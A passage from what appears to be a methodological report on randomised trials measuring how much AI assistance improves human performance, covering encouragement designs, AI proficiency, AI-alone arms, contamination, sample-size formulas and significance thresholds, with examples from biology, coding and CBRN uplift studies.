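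Randomising developers instead of tasks stops people from withholding particular tasks for fear of having to do them without AI. But developers in the control arm then have to give up AI for every task, so METR expects more of them to refuse to take part. This design also has less statistical power, and people can still change what they work on once they know their arm. It suits a short trial better than one that lasts months.

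### Evidence that takes AI from nobody

Observational studies avoid refusals because nobody has to work without AI. METR (2026) used transcripts to estimate how much time Claude Code saved seven of its technical staff in January 2026. The estimated speedups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times on the tasks where they used it. The transcripts have the opposite selection problem to METR's trial, because they include only work that people chose to do with AI. METR therefore treats these estimates as a soft upper bound on the true uplift.

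Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Their method, staggered difference-in-differences, compares the change at firms that have just adopted a tool with the change over the same period at firms that haven't yet. They found that AI raised coding productivity, but software output didn't rise to match. With AI agents, code review took longer and became a bottleneck. A trial that timed individual programmers could have missed this.

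The method assumes that both groups of firms would have changed in the same way without the tools. If firms tend to buy AI tools when they are also hiring better engineers, the estimated effect of AI will include some of the effect of those engineers. Researchers can check whether the groups were already diverging before adoption, but they can't rule out the effect of something else that changed at the same time.

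Surveys are cheaper than trials, and AI enthusiasts are happy to answer them. In METR's survey, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. On three questions about the value of their work, the median answers were lower, ranging from 1.4 to 2 times as much. The gap makes sense if AI leads people to do more tasks that weren't worth doing before. But only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and METR's own staff, who knew how badly developers had misjudged their own speed in 2025, reported the smallest gains in value. METR also examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see the work in only two cases, and was confident that both people had exaggerated.

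Informal polls are worse. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), some Anthropic employees estimated in October 2026 that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR, which was assessing the company, treated these answers as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them and because one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company equally. METR relied more on internal data about model development. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't fully check its conclusions.

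### Encouraging AI use instead of forbidding it

In an encouragement design, researchers randomly choose who gets encouragement to use AI, such as a reminder, a free licence or a training course. Nobody has to stop using AI, so keen users have little reason to refuse to take part.

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) comes close to this design. In a six-month experiment across several industries, researchers randomly gave some office workers access to Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for office software. Workers in the control arm could still use ChatGPT and other tools. The study used usage data to adjust for workers who were given Copilot but didn't use it, and for control workers who got access anyway.

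The adjustment resembles the earlier calculation of the complier effect. Suppose that a firm sends half its trainees a reminder that the assistant is available. Of those who get the reminder, 70% use AI, compared with 40% of the others. The reminder therefore changes the behaviour of 30 trainees in every 100. If using AI raises their success rate by 20 points, the success rate of the whole reminded group rises by only 6 points. Dividing the difference in success by the difference in use recovers the effect:

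0.06 / (0.70 − 0.40) = 0.20

For this to work, the reminder must affect success only by changing whether people use AI, and it must not discourage anyone from using it. A training course can easily break the first condition, because it also teaches existing users to use AI better. If training adds 5 points to the success rate of the 40% who would have used AI anyway, the difference between the groups rises from 6 points to 8, and the same calculation gives an effect of 27 points instead of 20.

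Randomising training is still useful for finding out what training achieves. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) describes a design in which people take a short self-directed AI course, for example over three working days, and researchers then measure how well they perform a task. An employer deciding whether to offer the course can use the difference in performance between people with and without it directly, without dividing it by anything.

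Encouragement designs need far more participants because they produce smaller differences between groups. Detecting a 6-point difference takes roughly 11 times as many people as detecting a 20-point one. The number needed grows as AI spreads, because if 95% of people already use AI, a reminder can raise use by at most 5 percentage points.

The design will recruit the enthusiastic developers whom METR lost, but it can't estimate what AI does for them because they use AI with or without the reminder.

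Researchers could help with this by reversing the nudge, letting everyone use AI but offering a randomly chosen half a bonus for each day they work without it. The trial would then estimate the effect of AI on people who give it up for the bonus, and a larger bonus would persuade keener users to do so. METR has suggested doing something similar in its survey by asking people how much they would accept to lose their AI tools for a month, then taking the tools away from some of them. Respondents would have to think harder about their answers, and researchers would learn how much it costs to recruit enthusiasts into a control arm.

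## Handling different and changing levels of skill with AI

Participants' AI proficiency affects a trial's result differently from their skill in the task itself. Two trainees who know the same amount about accounting can get very different help from the same assistant if one is better at using it. One uploads the whole ledger, explains what the company sells and asks which payments have no matching delivery, while the other types "find the mistakes" and gets general advice about checking accounts.

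Suppose half the trainees in the accounting trial are weak at accounts and half are strong, and half of each group are proficient with AI:

| Trainees | Success without AI | Success with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak at accounts, not proficient with AI | 15% | 20% | 5 points |
| Weak at accounts, proficient with AI | 15% | 50% | 35 points |
| Strong at accounts, not proficient with AI | 45% | 55% | 10 points |
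| Strong at accounts, proficient with AI | 45% | 75% | 30 points |

For the four groups combined, the success rates are 30% without AI and 50% with it, as before. Skill in accounting raises success in both arms, and in this example the uplift averages 20 percentage points for both weak and strong trainees. AI proficiency helps only people who have AI, so it changes the uplift, which averages 32.5 points for proficient trainees and 7.5 points for the others.

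Another team could test the same assistant on the same accounts and find an uplift of 27.5 points if 80% of its trainees were proficient with AI, or 12.5 points if only 20% were. Each result would be right for the trainees who took part but would not apply to the other group. Paskov and colleagues note that AI proficiency also changes over time. A trainee who is still learning to use the assistant has a different chance of success with AI in March than in May, so she no longer has one fixed result with AI.

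In their hacking contest, Tang and colleagues scored the players' security knowledge and AI experience separately. Players who knew little about security but had a lot of AI experience reached competitive scores, while players with intermediate security knowledge and little AI experience solved few challenges. This is weak evidence because the 41 players were spread over four levels of each skill, leaving very few in any combination. They also measured AI experience by the number of security challenges a player had solved with AI, so a high number partly reflects skill at security challenges.

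### Measuring AI proficiency before randomisation

Researchers should measure AI proficiency before they assign anyone to an arm, because the assignment can change how participants answer. In the eight-week biology trial, Hong and colleagues collected their baseline surveys at the fifth session, when the AI arm had already spent several sessions with chatbots. A participant who has just had a frustrating week with a chatbot may describe her earlier experience with AI differently.

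A questionnaire is the cheapest way to measure skill with AI. Most people can say roughly how often they use AI, but frequent use isn't the same as skill. A trainee who asks a chatbot for recipes every evening may never have given it a spreadsheet. Questions about particular things people have done, such as checking a chatbot's summary against the original document, are better than self-ratings. People can still misreport what they have done, as one developer in METR's first trial did with his hours using Cursor.

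A short practical test gives more direct evidence of skill with AI. In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, participants often left out information that the model needed and then failed to pick the right suggestion from its answer, which suggests that the test should cover both skills. In a 20-minute test, trainees could use a chatbot to answer a question about a long document and then try to find a false statement in another chatbot's reply. The subject should be unfamiliar to all of them, such as beekeeping rules, because a good accountant might pass a test about accounts without the AI.

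Alternatively, each trainee could take two short accounting tests, one with AI and one without, and her gain with AI would be her proficiency score. This score is noisy because each test is short. On a ten-question test, someone who gets half the questions right on average will typically score about 1.6 questions above or below that by chance. The typical error in the difference between two such tests is about 2.2 questions. The scores are precise enough to sort people into two or three bands, but not to rank them.

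Usage logs don't depend on memory. An employer's records may show whether someone uploads files, asks follow-up questions or compares models. These records miss anything done on a private account, and staff need to agree to share them. Heavy use also may not indicate skill, because people may send many messages when the first ones fail. In the hacking contest, less expert players repeatedly sent similar prompts in the hope of a better reply, which Tang and colleagues call "answer shopping".

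### Whom to include and whom to train

Once researchers know how proficient participants are, they have several options, and each changes the estimand.

| Choice | What the trial estimates | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Take users as they come | The effect on people with today's AI proficiency | The result dates quickly |
| Screen for proficiency | The effect on people who are already good with AI | Few people qualify |
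| Stratify by proficiency | The effect on the whole group, and on each band | Some bands are small |
| Train everyone before randomisation | The effect of AI on trained people | The course also improves work without AI |
| Train only the AI arm | The effect of AI and training together | Readers credit the AI with the training's effect |
| Allow a practice period | The effect on people with that much practice | Participants also get better at the task itself |

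Enrolling users with whatever AI skills they already have is right for a firm that wants to know what will happen if it buys licences next month and offers no training. The team should still measure participants' AI proficiency so that readers at other firms can judge whether their own staff are similar.

Screening suits a trial about misuse, where the concern is people who have made the effort to learn the tool. In the example above, a trial with only proficient trainees would find an uplift of 32.5 points instead of 20. But screening is expensive: if one applicant in five passes the test, the team has to test 500 people to fill 100 places. People who pass may also differ from other applicants in other ways, such as being younger or better at accounts. The comparison between the arms remains fair because the team screens everyone before randomisation, but the result applies only to people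 like those who passed.

Stratifying keeps everybody in the trial and gives each arm the same share of proficient people. The team can then report the uplift in each band and reweight the bands to estimate the uplift in a different population. If a firm expects 80% of its trainees to be proficient in two years, the forecast uplift is 27.5 points. This assumes that people who become proficient later will gain as much from AI as those who are proficient now. Those who learned early may have more aptitude for it, so the forecast could be too high.

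Training complicates the estimand more than the other choices. Suppose a one-day course on using AI produces these success rates in the accounting trial:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Without the course | 30% | 50% |
| With the course | 33% | 56% |

The course helps a little even without AI because its exercises use sample accounts. If nobody takes it, the trial finds an uplift of 20 points. If everyone takes it, the trial compares 56% with 33% and finds 23 points. If only the AI arm takes it, the trial finds 26:

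E[Y_i(AI, trained)] − E[Y_i(no AI, untrained)] = 0.56 − 0.30 = 0.26

A firm that will give every new user the course needs the 26-point figure. If an AI developer reported that figure as the effect of the model, it would be crediting the model with 6 points that came from the course. To separate the two effects, researchers can randomise the course as well as the AI, which gives them all four cells of the table. If that needs too many people, they can give the control arm an equally long course in web search. The trial then compares trained AI users with trained web users, and participants in neither arm feel neglected.

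Hong and colleagues gave everyone a four-hour course before randomisation. It covered prompting, image tools, reading documents with AI and guarding against made-up answers, without focusing on any one company's models. Its exercises used general examples close to biology but not the trial's tasks. When training comes before assignment, people who find the course tedious and leave do not count as dropouts from an arm. One sentence in the methods confusingly lists the training as part of what the AI arm received, and a reader who saw only that sentence would take the result for the combined effect of AI and training.

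A practice period gives people time to get used to the system before researchers measure anything. The control arm should practise on the same accounts without AI. Otherwise the AI arm will have had two extra weeks of accounting practice, and any gain from that practice will look like uplift from AI.

### Biology novices who used AI, and the models alone

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* left participants' AI proficiency largely to chance. The study, by Scale AI (which supplies training data for AI models) and SecureBio (a biosecurity research organisation), describes no AI training and no measure of AI proficiency, though some participants had experience of testing language models or writing prompts for them.

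The study used models from the first half of 2025 and eight sets of computer-based tasks. Ten people, mostly with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with AI and without it. Another 47 people with backgrounds in science or engineering did the coding tasks and a long virology exercise. Each typically completed one task in a randomly assigned condition.

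With AI, overall accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, and the novices' score on virology troubleshooting rose from 5.1% to 27.7%. But on most of the task sets with available figures, the best model alone scored higher than the novices who could use it.

| Task set | Novices with AI | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Work with human pathogens | 41.3% | 41.1% |
| Molecular biology methods | 25.3% | 49.2% |
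| LAB-Bench (practical biology research) | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) | 27.8% | 10.7% |

The 41.1% and 10.7% are averages across models, while the 49.2% and 60.5% appear to be the best model's scores. Comparing novices with the best model is a little unfair, because nobody had told them which one it was. A fairer comparison uses the average score across models, or the score of a model that the researchers name in advance.

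Humanity's Last Exam is the clear exception, since novices with AI beat even the best model's score of 21.1%. The study suggests that talking with a model is especially useful for open-ended questions. A simpler explanation is that some participants may have found the exam questions posted in full online, and the team stopped collecting data on the exam early for this reason, after 18 questions. That is too little data to show that people add something the models lack.

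The written and multiple-choice results cover roughly 400 answers from only ten people, most of them in-person staff, so a few able or unusual participants could move the averages a lot. The coding results come from about 15 people per task, or seven or eight per condition if the split was even. Novice status was also self-reported, and one participant's notes on a task without AI mention "past wet lab work".

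Because the conditions alternated, participants could predict whether they would have AI next. Someone could put less effort into a question without AI, knowing they would have it for the next one, which would exaggerate the uplift. Carry-over probably reduced the measured uplift, since what a chatbot explained on one question could help with later questions without AI. Alternation spread the AI answers over the whole two months, so general practice can't explain the gap between scores with and without AI. But the AI scores combine people's first attempts with a chatbot and their attempts after weeks of use. The team recorded scores at half-hour intervals within tasks. Plotting the uplift against weeks in the study would help show whether participants were getting better at using AI.

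In the long virology exercise, both arms had the source paper, so the exercise couldn't test whether AI helps a beginner find the right literature. Novices scored 58.2% without AI and 53.4% with it, but the difference was not significant.

In the study, novices with AI also beat experts without AI on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices had up to 90 minutes on tests such as virology troubleshooting, so some of the novices' lead may come from extra time.

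None of this is likely to account for the main result. Novices with AI did better on seven of the eight task sets, often by a factor of three or more. The size of the gain is much less certain than its direction, and the result applies to a small group whose AI proficiency nobody measured.

### What an AI-alone arm adds

In an AI-alone arm, researchers give the tasks to the AI system instead of to participants, run it several times and score its answers the same way as people's. When uplift is small, the results help explain why. Suppose the assistant in the accounting trial finds every error 70% of the time by itself, while trainees using it do so 50% of the time. The trainees are failing to get, recognise or accept some correct answers, and a course on using the assistant might help. If the assistant alone also succeeded 50% of the time, teaching people to prompt it better would probably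 achieve less. If it succeeded only 35% of the time, the trainees would be adding something of their own.

The gap was far larger in the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, where the models alone scored 94.9% and people using them scored under 34.5%. The task was easier for the models alone because they received the full scenario, whereas users often left out parts of it.

Participants in *LLM Novice Uplift* had the questions in writing and could paste them into a model, so missing information is a less likely explanation there. Of the participants with AI, 80.5% asked a model for a direct answer at least once, and 51.9% expressed doubt about which model's answer to trust. (These percentages fit a count out of 77, but only 57 people took part, so some people were probably counted more than once.) Participants may have had more trouble judging the answers than getting them.

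The study reports that novices who deferred more to the models did better, which makes sense on tests where the models are far more accurate than the users. Deferring more would be bad advice in the biology trial's cloning task, where models often gave wrong DNA sequences. A proficient user knows when to defer, so researchers shouldn't use deference itself as a measure of proficiency.

An AI-alone score depends on who chooses the model, writes the prompt and decides which tools it gets. Tang and colleagues tried 12 agent set-ups, and the best scored 4,900 of 7,700 points and cost $96.32 to run. Results differed sharply between agent designs, although every design did badly with weaker models. An AI-alone arm with a single careless prompt would have given a very different impression of what the players could have achieved.

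The long virology exercise shows several ways this comparison can go wrong. Participants received a paper that the models didn't, so the models had to search for literature themselves. In one part, the participants' instructions left out a section worth three of the ten marking criteria, so the team graded people on seven criteria and models on ten. Two models refused most or all of the prompts, and each refusal counted as zero. A refusal rate is useful but should be reported separately from the quality of the answers the models gave.

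Researchers should give the AI-alone arm the same materials and marking scheme as the participants, and fix the models, prompts and number of runs before seeing any scores. They shouldn't treat its score as the most that people using AI can achieve, since people can catch a model's mistakes. An AI-alone arm isn't possible for laboratory work that a chatbot can't physically carry out. The best substitute in that case is a small group of people who are very good with AI but new to the task.

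### Did heavier users do better?

The biology trial offers little evidence that people who had four hours of training and used AI heavily did well, though one might expect this if AI proficiency matters so much. Use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) over the eight weeks, and averaged 23 prompts a day. About 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image to ChatGPT or Gemini, even though a photograph of cells could have been useful. The trial had no record of files sent to Claude.

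Hong and colleagues looked for factors linked to success in cell culture, the only one of the later tasks with enough successes to analyse. They found no significant link with the amount of AI use, the number of images or self-reported experience with language models. In the AI arm, the more experienced people did slightly worse.

The trial was too small to show whether AI proficiency matters. For each standard deviation of extra use, the estimated odds of success were 1.39 times as high (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 2.73). Starting from the AI arm's success rate of about 69%, that is a rise to 75%, but the interval runs from 61%, which would be a fall, to 86%.

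People also chose how much to use AI. Someone whose cells kept dying had more reason to ask for help than someone whose first attempt worked, so comparing results by amount of AI use could hide a real benefit. Token counts also don't measure whether people asked good questions or repeated bad ones.

The trial did find a link between success and nonverbal reasoning, which was measured with a puzzle test at the end. Each additional standard deviation on the test was associated with 1.91 times the odds of success, and the association was similar in both arms. Reasoning ability therefore looks more like task skill, which raises performance with and without AI, than like AI proficiency.

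The trial also cannot show whether the four-hour course worked, because everyone took it. Hong and colleagues suggest that good use of AI may take more expertise than participants gained from the course and their own practice, and that future trials could train people more intensively and more often. A team that follows this suggestion should randomise the length of the training, for example by giving half of the AI arm four hours and the other half 20.

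### Estimating what practised users could achieve

A trial with today's users probably understates how much AI could help people with more practice. When a model alone does much better than the people using it, those people aren't getting all the help it could give them. Some will learn how to get more of it, and products will become easier to use.

Practice doesn't always improve performance quickly. The developers in METR's first trial showed no clear improvement over 50 hours of using Cursor. People may also become less careful as they get used to a system that is usually right. If a model gives wrong answers about cloning, a skilled user may waste less time on them but still won't get correct answers from the model.

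Short trials can't reliably forecast eventual uplift from the gains participants make during a practice period. Suppose uplift in the accounting trial is 12 points in the first month, 17 in the second and 20 in the third. Uplift grows by 5 points and then by 3, so the second gain is 60% of the first. If the gains keep shrinking at that rate, uplift will level off at 24.5 points. But the same calculation would give a final uplift of about 20 points if the third month's figure were 19, and 37 points if it were 21. With 100 people in each arm, the margin of error is about 13 points either way, which is too large to distinguish between third-month uplifts of 19, 20 and 21 points.

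Including people who are already practised with AI is more reliable than extrapolating how they would perform. A team could recruit 40 trainees who pass a demanding test of AI skill and randomise them separately from the rest. The estimate for such a small group will be rough, but it is based on observed performance. Researchers can also see how these trainees work and teach their methods to others in the next trial.

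For tasks done entirely on a computer, the AI-alone score may be the better guide to what a determined person could soon achieve. Autonomous agents write their own prompts and choose their own tools, so in the hacking contest they avoided the difficulties that held back human players. A user who can hand over the whole task needs much less skill with AI than someone who has to guide a chatbot step by step. A trial of chatbot use would then understate the uplift even if its participants had practised for months, because it would measure how well they guide a chatbot, which would no longer be the skill that mattered.

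## Setting the sample size

With 100 trainees in each arm, the accounting trial will probably detect a 20-point uplift, but it can't tell whether uplift is still growing from month to month. The number of people a trial needs depends mainly on the size of the effect that researchers want to detect. For two success rates, p₀ without AI and p₁ with it, a common formula for the number in each arm is:

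n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

The first bracket reflects the risks of error that researchers accept. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, z_α is 1.96, and the trial has a 5% chance of a false alarm if AI makes no difference. For 80% power, z_β is 0.84, and the trial has a 20% chance of missing an effect of the expected size. The second bracket measures how much the results vary by chance. For success rates of 30% and 50%:

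n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.21 + 0.25) / 0.20² ≈ 91

The trial needs 91 trainees in each arm, or 182 in total. A slightly different version of the formula in *Statistical primer*, a guide to these calculations, gives 93 per arm. Smaller effects need much larger samples, because the formula divides by the square of the uplift. Detecting half the uplift, a rise from 30% to 40%, takes 354 trainees per arm, nearly four times as many.

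### When people don't follow their assignment

Suppose trainees succeed 50% of the time if they use AI and 30% if they don't, but only 80% of the AI arm opens the assistant and 10% of the control arm secretly uses one. The AI arm's success rate is 30% + 0.8 × 20% = 46%, and the control arm's is 30% + 0.1 × 20% = 32%. The expected difference falls from 20 points to 14, so the trial needs about 187 trainees per arm. A team that overlooks this drop and recruits 100 per arm has 54% power instead of the 84% it expects.

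As a shortcut, researchers can divide the original sample size by the square of the difference in AI use between the arms. Here that means dividing by (0.8 − 0.1)² = 0.49, which roughly doubles the sample. At the rates of AI use recorded in METR's first trial, about 84% and 6%, a trial would need about 1.6 times as many participants.

Contamination is common in other fields too. *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination* found that in a typical mental health trial, about one in eight control participants received the treatment being tested. If everyone in the AI arm used the assistant, contamination at that rate would increase the required sample by about 30%. Contamination could easily be higher in AI trials, since opening a chatbot is much easier than obtaining a course of therapy.

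Increasing the sample to 187 trainees per arm restores the trial's power, so the team can reliably detect the 14-point intention-to-treat effect, but that effect is still 6 points smaller than the effect on people who use the assistant. *Heterogeneity in pragmatic randomised trials* makes the same point about contamination, which can bias a result however many people take part.

### When researchers randomise offices

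Randomising whole offices to limit contamination also requires a larger sample. How much larger depends on the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the variation in results that lies between offices. With *m* trainees in each office, researchers multiply the sample by the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9

With ten trainees per office and a within-office correlation of 0.1, the accounting trial needs 173 trainees per arm instead of 91, which means 18 offices per arm. If the offices were larger, the trial would need fewer of them, but at this correlation it would still need at least ten per arm, however many trainees worked in each.

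Magill, Ismail and colleagues (2015), in *Addressing treatment contamination in the design and analysis of trials*, predicted that randomising groups would be more efficient than randomising individuals only if contamination was high, the groups were small and the correlation within them was modest. The accounting example fits this prediction. If everyone in the AI arm uses the assistant, randomising individuals requires fewer people until about 27% of the control arm uses AI, or about 49% with offices of 30.

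This calculation considers only power and assumes that randomising offices prevents all contamination. A team that needs an undiluted estimate may reasonably randomise offices even at lower rates of contamination and accept a larger sample. But *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* warns that randomising groups also increases the risk of bias, and recommends randomising individuals wherever possible.

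### Comparing uplift between subgroups

Suppose the team also wants to know whether AI helps experienced trainees more than inexperienced ones, and that half the trainees are in each group. The team then has to estimate the uplift separately for each group, using half the participants each time, and subtract one from the other. The standard error of that difference is twice that of the overall uplift, so the team needs four times as many people to detect a difference as large as the overall uplift as it needs to detect the overall uplift itself. If the difference is half as large, it needs sixteen times as many.

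This is why a subgroup difference half the size of the main effect needs 16 times the sample, as Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation*. In the accounting trial, detecting a 10-point difference in uplift between the two groups would take about 2,900 trainees. The *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advise planning for about four times the sample, which is enough only if the subgroup difference is as large as the main effect.

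Some subgroup differences may be that large. In the earlier example, uplift was 32.5 points for trainees proficient with AI and 7.5 points for the others. A trial could detect that 25-point gap with about 450 people. Planning for one subgroup comparison makes sense if there is a strong reason to expect a big difference, and any others should be treated as exploratory.

### Why the biology trial was too small

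Hong and colleagues calculated a sample size for their biology trial but still recruited too few people, because success was much rarer than they had assumed. Based on pilot simulations, they had expected AI to raise the success rate from 53% to 58% for cell culture, from 58.5% to 85.5% for molecular cloning, and from 42% to 63% for virus production.

The primary outcome required success in all three tasks. If success in each task were independent of the others, the rate without AI would be 0.53 × 0.585 × 0.42 = 13%. The team assumed that people who succeeded at cell culture were also more likely to succeed at virus production, which raised the rate to 18.8%. The same assumption gave a rate of 40.4% with AI. For a one-sided 5% test with 90% power, they needed about 75 people per arm. They aimed for 160 participants to allow for dropout and enrolled 153.

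Subject experts and skilled forecasters were less optimistic. In a companion study, they predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. At those rates, the same test would have needed 116 people per arm, and the trial as run would have had about 77% power. In the trial, only about 6% of participants completed the sequence, and the rate was no higher in the AI arm.

Without AI, 55% of the control arm succeeded at cell culture, close to the 53% assumed in the sample size calculation. (Hong and colleagues write that success was much higher than anticipated, which is hard to reconcile with their assumption.) The other two assumptions were far too high. In the control arm, 18% succeeded at cloning instead of the assumed 58.5%, and 12% at virus production instead of 42%.

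Such errors compound when an outcome requires several successes. If people are only 80% as likely as expected to succeed at each of three unrelated tasks, only about half the expected share will succeed at all three. The team had also expected AI to help most with cloning, but the AI arm did slightly worse on that task.

To detect a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% with the same test and power, the trial would have needed about 347 people per arm, or almost 700 in total, more than four times as many as took part. With a two-sided test and 80% power, as in the accounting trial, it would have needed 318 per arm. Hong and colleagues estimate that their trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% to detect a tripling.

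### What a pilot can and cannot tell

Hong and colleagues suggest using larger pilots to estimate the control arm's success rate. In a pilot of 40 people without AI, seven or eight would be expected to complete the core sequence if the true rate were 18.8%, but only two or three if it were 6.6%. An eight-week pilot of that size is expensive, but it costs less than an eight-week trial that is too small.

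Pilots can also settle practical questions about the design. *Set up and assessment of progression criteria for internal pilots* describes a school trial of a lesson and text messages about toothbrushing. The researchers began by randomising year groups within schools, which needed fewer schools, but they could switch to randomising whole schools if the pilot showed that randomising year groups wasn't feasible. An AI trial could similarly use its pilot to measure how many control participants use AI and how many participants in the AI arm don't use it.

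A pilot is much less useful for estimating uplift. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a protein. Five had the web, and five had the web and ChatGPT o1. The last column shows the sample size a team would calculate if it took each result at face value:

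| Outcome | Web only | Web and AI | Implied sample per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 20 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 79 |
| Test confirmed the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 95 |

The results of the ten-person pilot could justify a trial of 40 people or of 190, because one person's result changes an arm's success rate by 20 percentage points. Experts also helped participants who got stuck. The pilot was good evidence that such a study is feasible, and it showed that the task was too easy to separate the arms well.

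The Los Alamos team's advice on sample size is less convincing. The team suggests making the AI arm about as large as one divided by the probability that an attacker would stop using AI after a failed attempt. If that probability is 1%, the arm should have about 100 people, supposedly enough to detect uplift that occurs 1% of the time. But an attacker's persistence doesn't determine how often AI helps. Even if AI enabled 1% of people to succeed, there would be a 37% chance that an arm of 100 included none of them.

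Larger pilots have the same weakness. Gelman and colleagues give the example of a medical pilot with 100 patients per arm, in which 94% of treated patients and 90% of control patients survive. The estimated effect is 4 percentage points, with a standard error of about 4 points. If the true effect is 1 point, a team that plans around the estimate will recruit only a sixteenth of the patients it needs.

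A trial that is too small can also exaggerate the effects it does find. With 100 trainees per arm, the measured uplift in the accounting trial must be about 13 points or more to be significant. If the assistant's true uplift is 5 points, any significant finding of uplift would be at least two and a half times the true value.

It is safer to base the sample size on the smallest uplift that would change someone's decision, and then ask whether an effect that large is plausible. In Gelman and colleagues' method for judging plausibility, researchers start with the effect when the treatment works as intended, halve it because many people will benefit less, and halve it again on the default assumption that half of all participants won't benefit at all. The expected average effect is then a quarter of the original figure.

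If the accounting trial's 20 points were the effect when everything works, this method would predict an average uplift of 5 points, and the trial would need 1,374 trainees per arm. That seems too pessimistic as a general rule for AI, because some trials have found very large effects. The method is still useful because a team using it has to think about who would gain nothing. In an AI trial, the team can replace the default half with an estimate, from a pilot, of how many people will ignore the assistant.

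### Should new claims need p below 0.005?

The *Principles* propose that researchers require a p-value below 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for new claims about the effects of AI. They argue that early studies set precedents for a young field and that researchers have many chances to choose an analysis that gives a striking result. They allow looser thresholds for direct replications and for pre-registered trials with more than 1,000 people per group.

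Center for Open Science's *We should redefine statistical significance* estimates that the stricter threshold requires samples about 70% larger for the same power. The accounting trial fits that estimate:

| Rule for claiming uplift | Chance of wrongly claiming uplift if AI does nothing | Trainees per arm for 80% power | Power with 100 per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided p below 0.05 | 5% | 72 | 90% |
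| Two-sided p below 0.05 | 2.5% | 91 | 84% |
| Two-sided p below 0.005 | 0.25% | 154 | 56% |

The benefit of a stricter significance threshold depends on how often AI tools have a real effect. Suppose researchers run 100 trials with 80% power, and only ten of the tools work. At the 5% level, they can expect eight correct findings and four or five false ones, so more than a third of their findings are wrong. At the 0.5% level, about one in 20 is wrong. But if half the tools work, only about 6% of findings are wrong even at the 5% level. The stricter threshold helps most with surprising claims. If the main worry is that researchers will choose a convenient analysis, committing to one in advance is a more direct remedy.

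In a trial of dangerous capabilities, a missed effect may be worse than a false alarm, because a false alarm might delay a model or lead its developer to add unnecessary safeguards, while a missed effect might lead to the release of a model that helps people cause serious harm. With 100 people per arm, the stricter rule of p below 0.005 raises the chance of missing the accounting trial's effect from 16% to 44%. Hong and colleagues instead used a one-sided 5% test and aimed for 90% power, which is better for a trial meant to give early warning. The stricter rule suits a company advertising that its product makes accountants better at their jobs.

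Researchers can also require a minimum effect size. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights in which non-experts planned simulated attacks with or without a model. The researchers count uplift as "material" only if it is both statistically significant and large enough to matter. This prevents a very large trial from raising concern over a trivial effect, but it can also reduce power. If the observed uplift must reach 20 points and the true uplift is exactly 20 points, about half of all trials will fall short by chance, however many people take part. To detect a true uplift of 20 points reliably, a team has to set the minimum observed uplift below 20 points.

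### Showing that uplift stays below a limit

A trial that finds no significant uplift hasn't shown that uplift is small. Gupta and colleagues cite an earlier RAND study that compared attack plans from 15 teams, some with a language model and some with only the internet, and found no significant difference (p = 0.64). If the teams were split about evenly, the study would have had 80% power only to detect a difference of at least about 1.5 standard deviations, which is very large.

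For a trial that aims to put the whole confidence interval below a limit Δ, the sample depends on the distance between the limit and the uplift that researchers expect, τ:

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (Δ − τ)²

Suppose the accounting team expects an uplift of 20 points and wants to show that it is below 30. The expected uplift is 10 points from that limit, half its distance from zero, so the team needs four times as many people as before, about 362 per arm. With 100 per arm, it would have only a 31% chance of showing this. If the true uplift is close to 30 points, no practical sample size would be large enough.

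Ruling out an uplift can take many participants when success is rare. Suppose a team wants to show that AI less than doubles the 6.6% success rate on the biology trial's core sequence, which means ruling out an uplift of 6.6 percentage points or more. The trial needs about 223 people per arm if AI makes no difference, and about 520 if AI adds 2 points. These figures are rough because the formula is less accurate when few people succeed.

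A false positive now means declaring a model safe when its uplift is at or above the limit, so a strict significance threshold such as 0.005 protects the public. In the example where AI makes no difference, that threshold would raise the sample from 223 to about 377 participants per arm. Low power now makes the trial more likely to fail to clear a model within the limit, which mostly harms the developer.

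In this kind of trial, a large sample doesn't correct for people in the control arm who use AI or people in the AI arm who don't. Suppose AI raises success by 35 percentage points among people who use it, and the limit is 30. If 80% of the AI arm and 10% of the control arm use AI, the expected difference between the arms is only 24.5 points. A small trial would probably be inconclusive, while a very large one would almost certainly show uplift below the limit, even though the gain for people who use AI is above it.

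## Keeping the AI system fixed and the control arm free of AI

The assistant in the accounting trial can change while the trial is running, and trainees in the control arm can find AI elsewhere.

### How the AI system changes

A provider can change the model, filters, tools or system prompt (standing instructions that users don't normally see) without changing the name on the screen. Researchers told Paskov and colleagues that they often couldn't see which version their participants were using.

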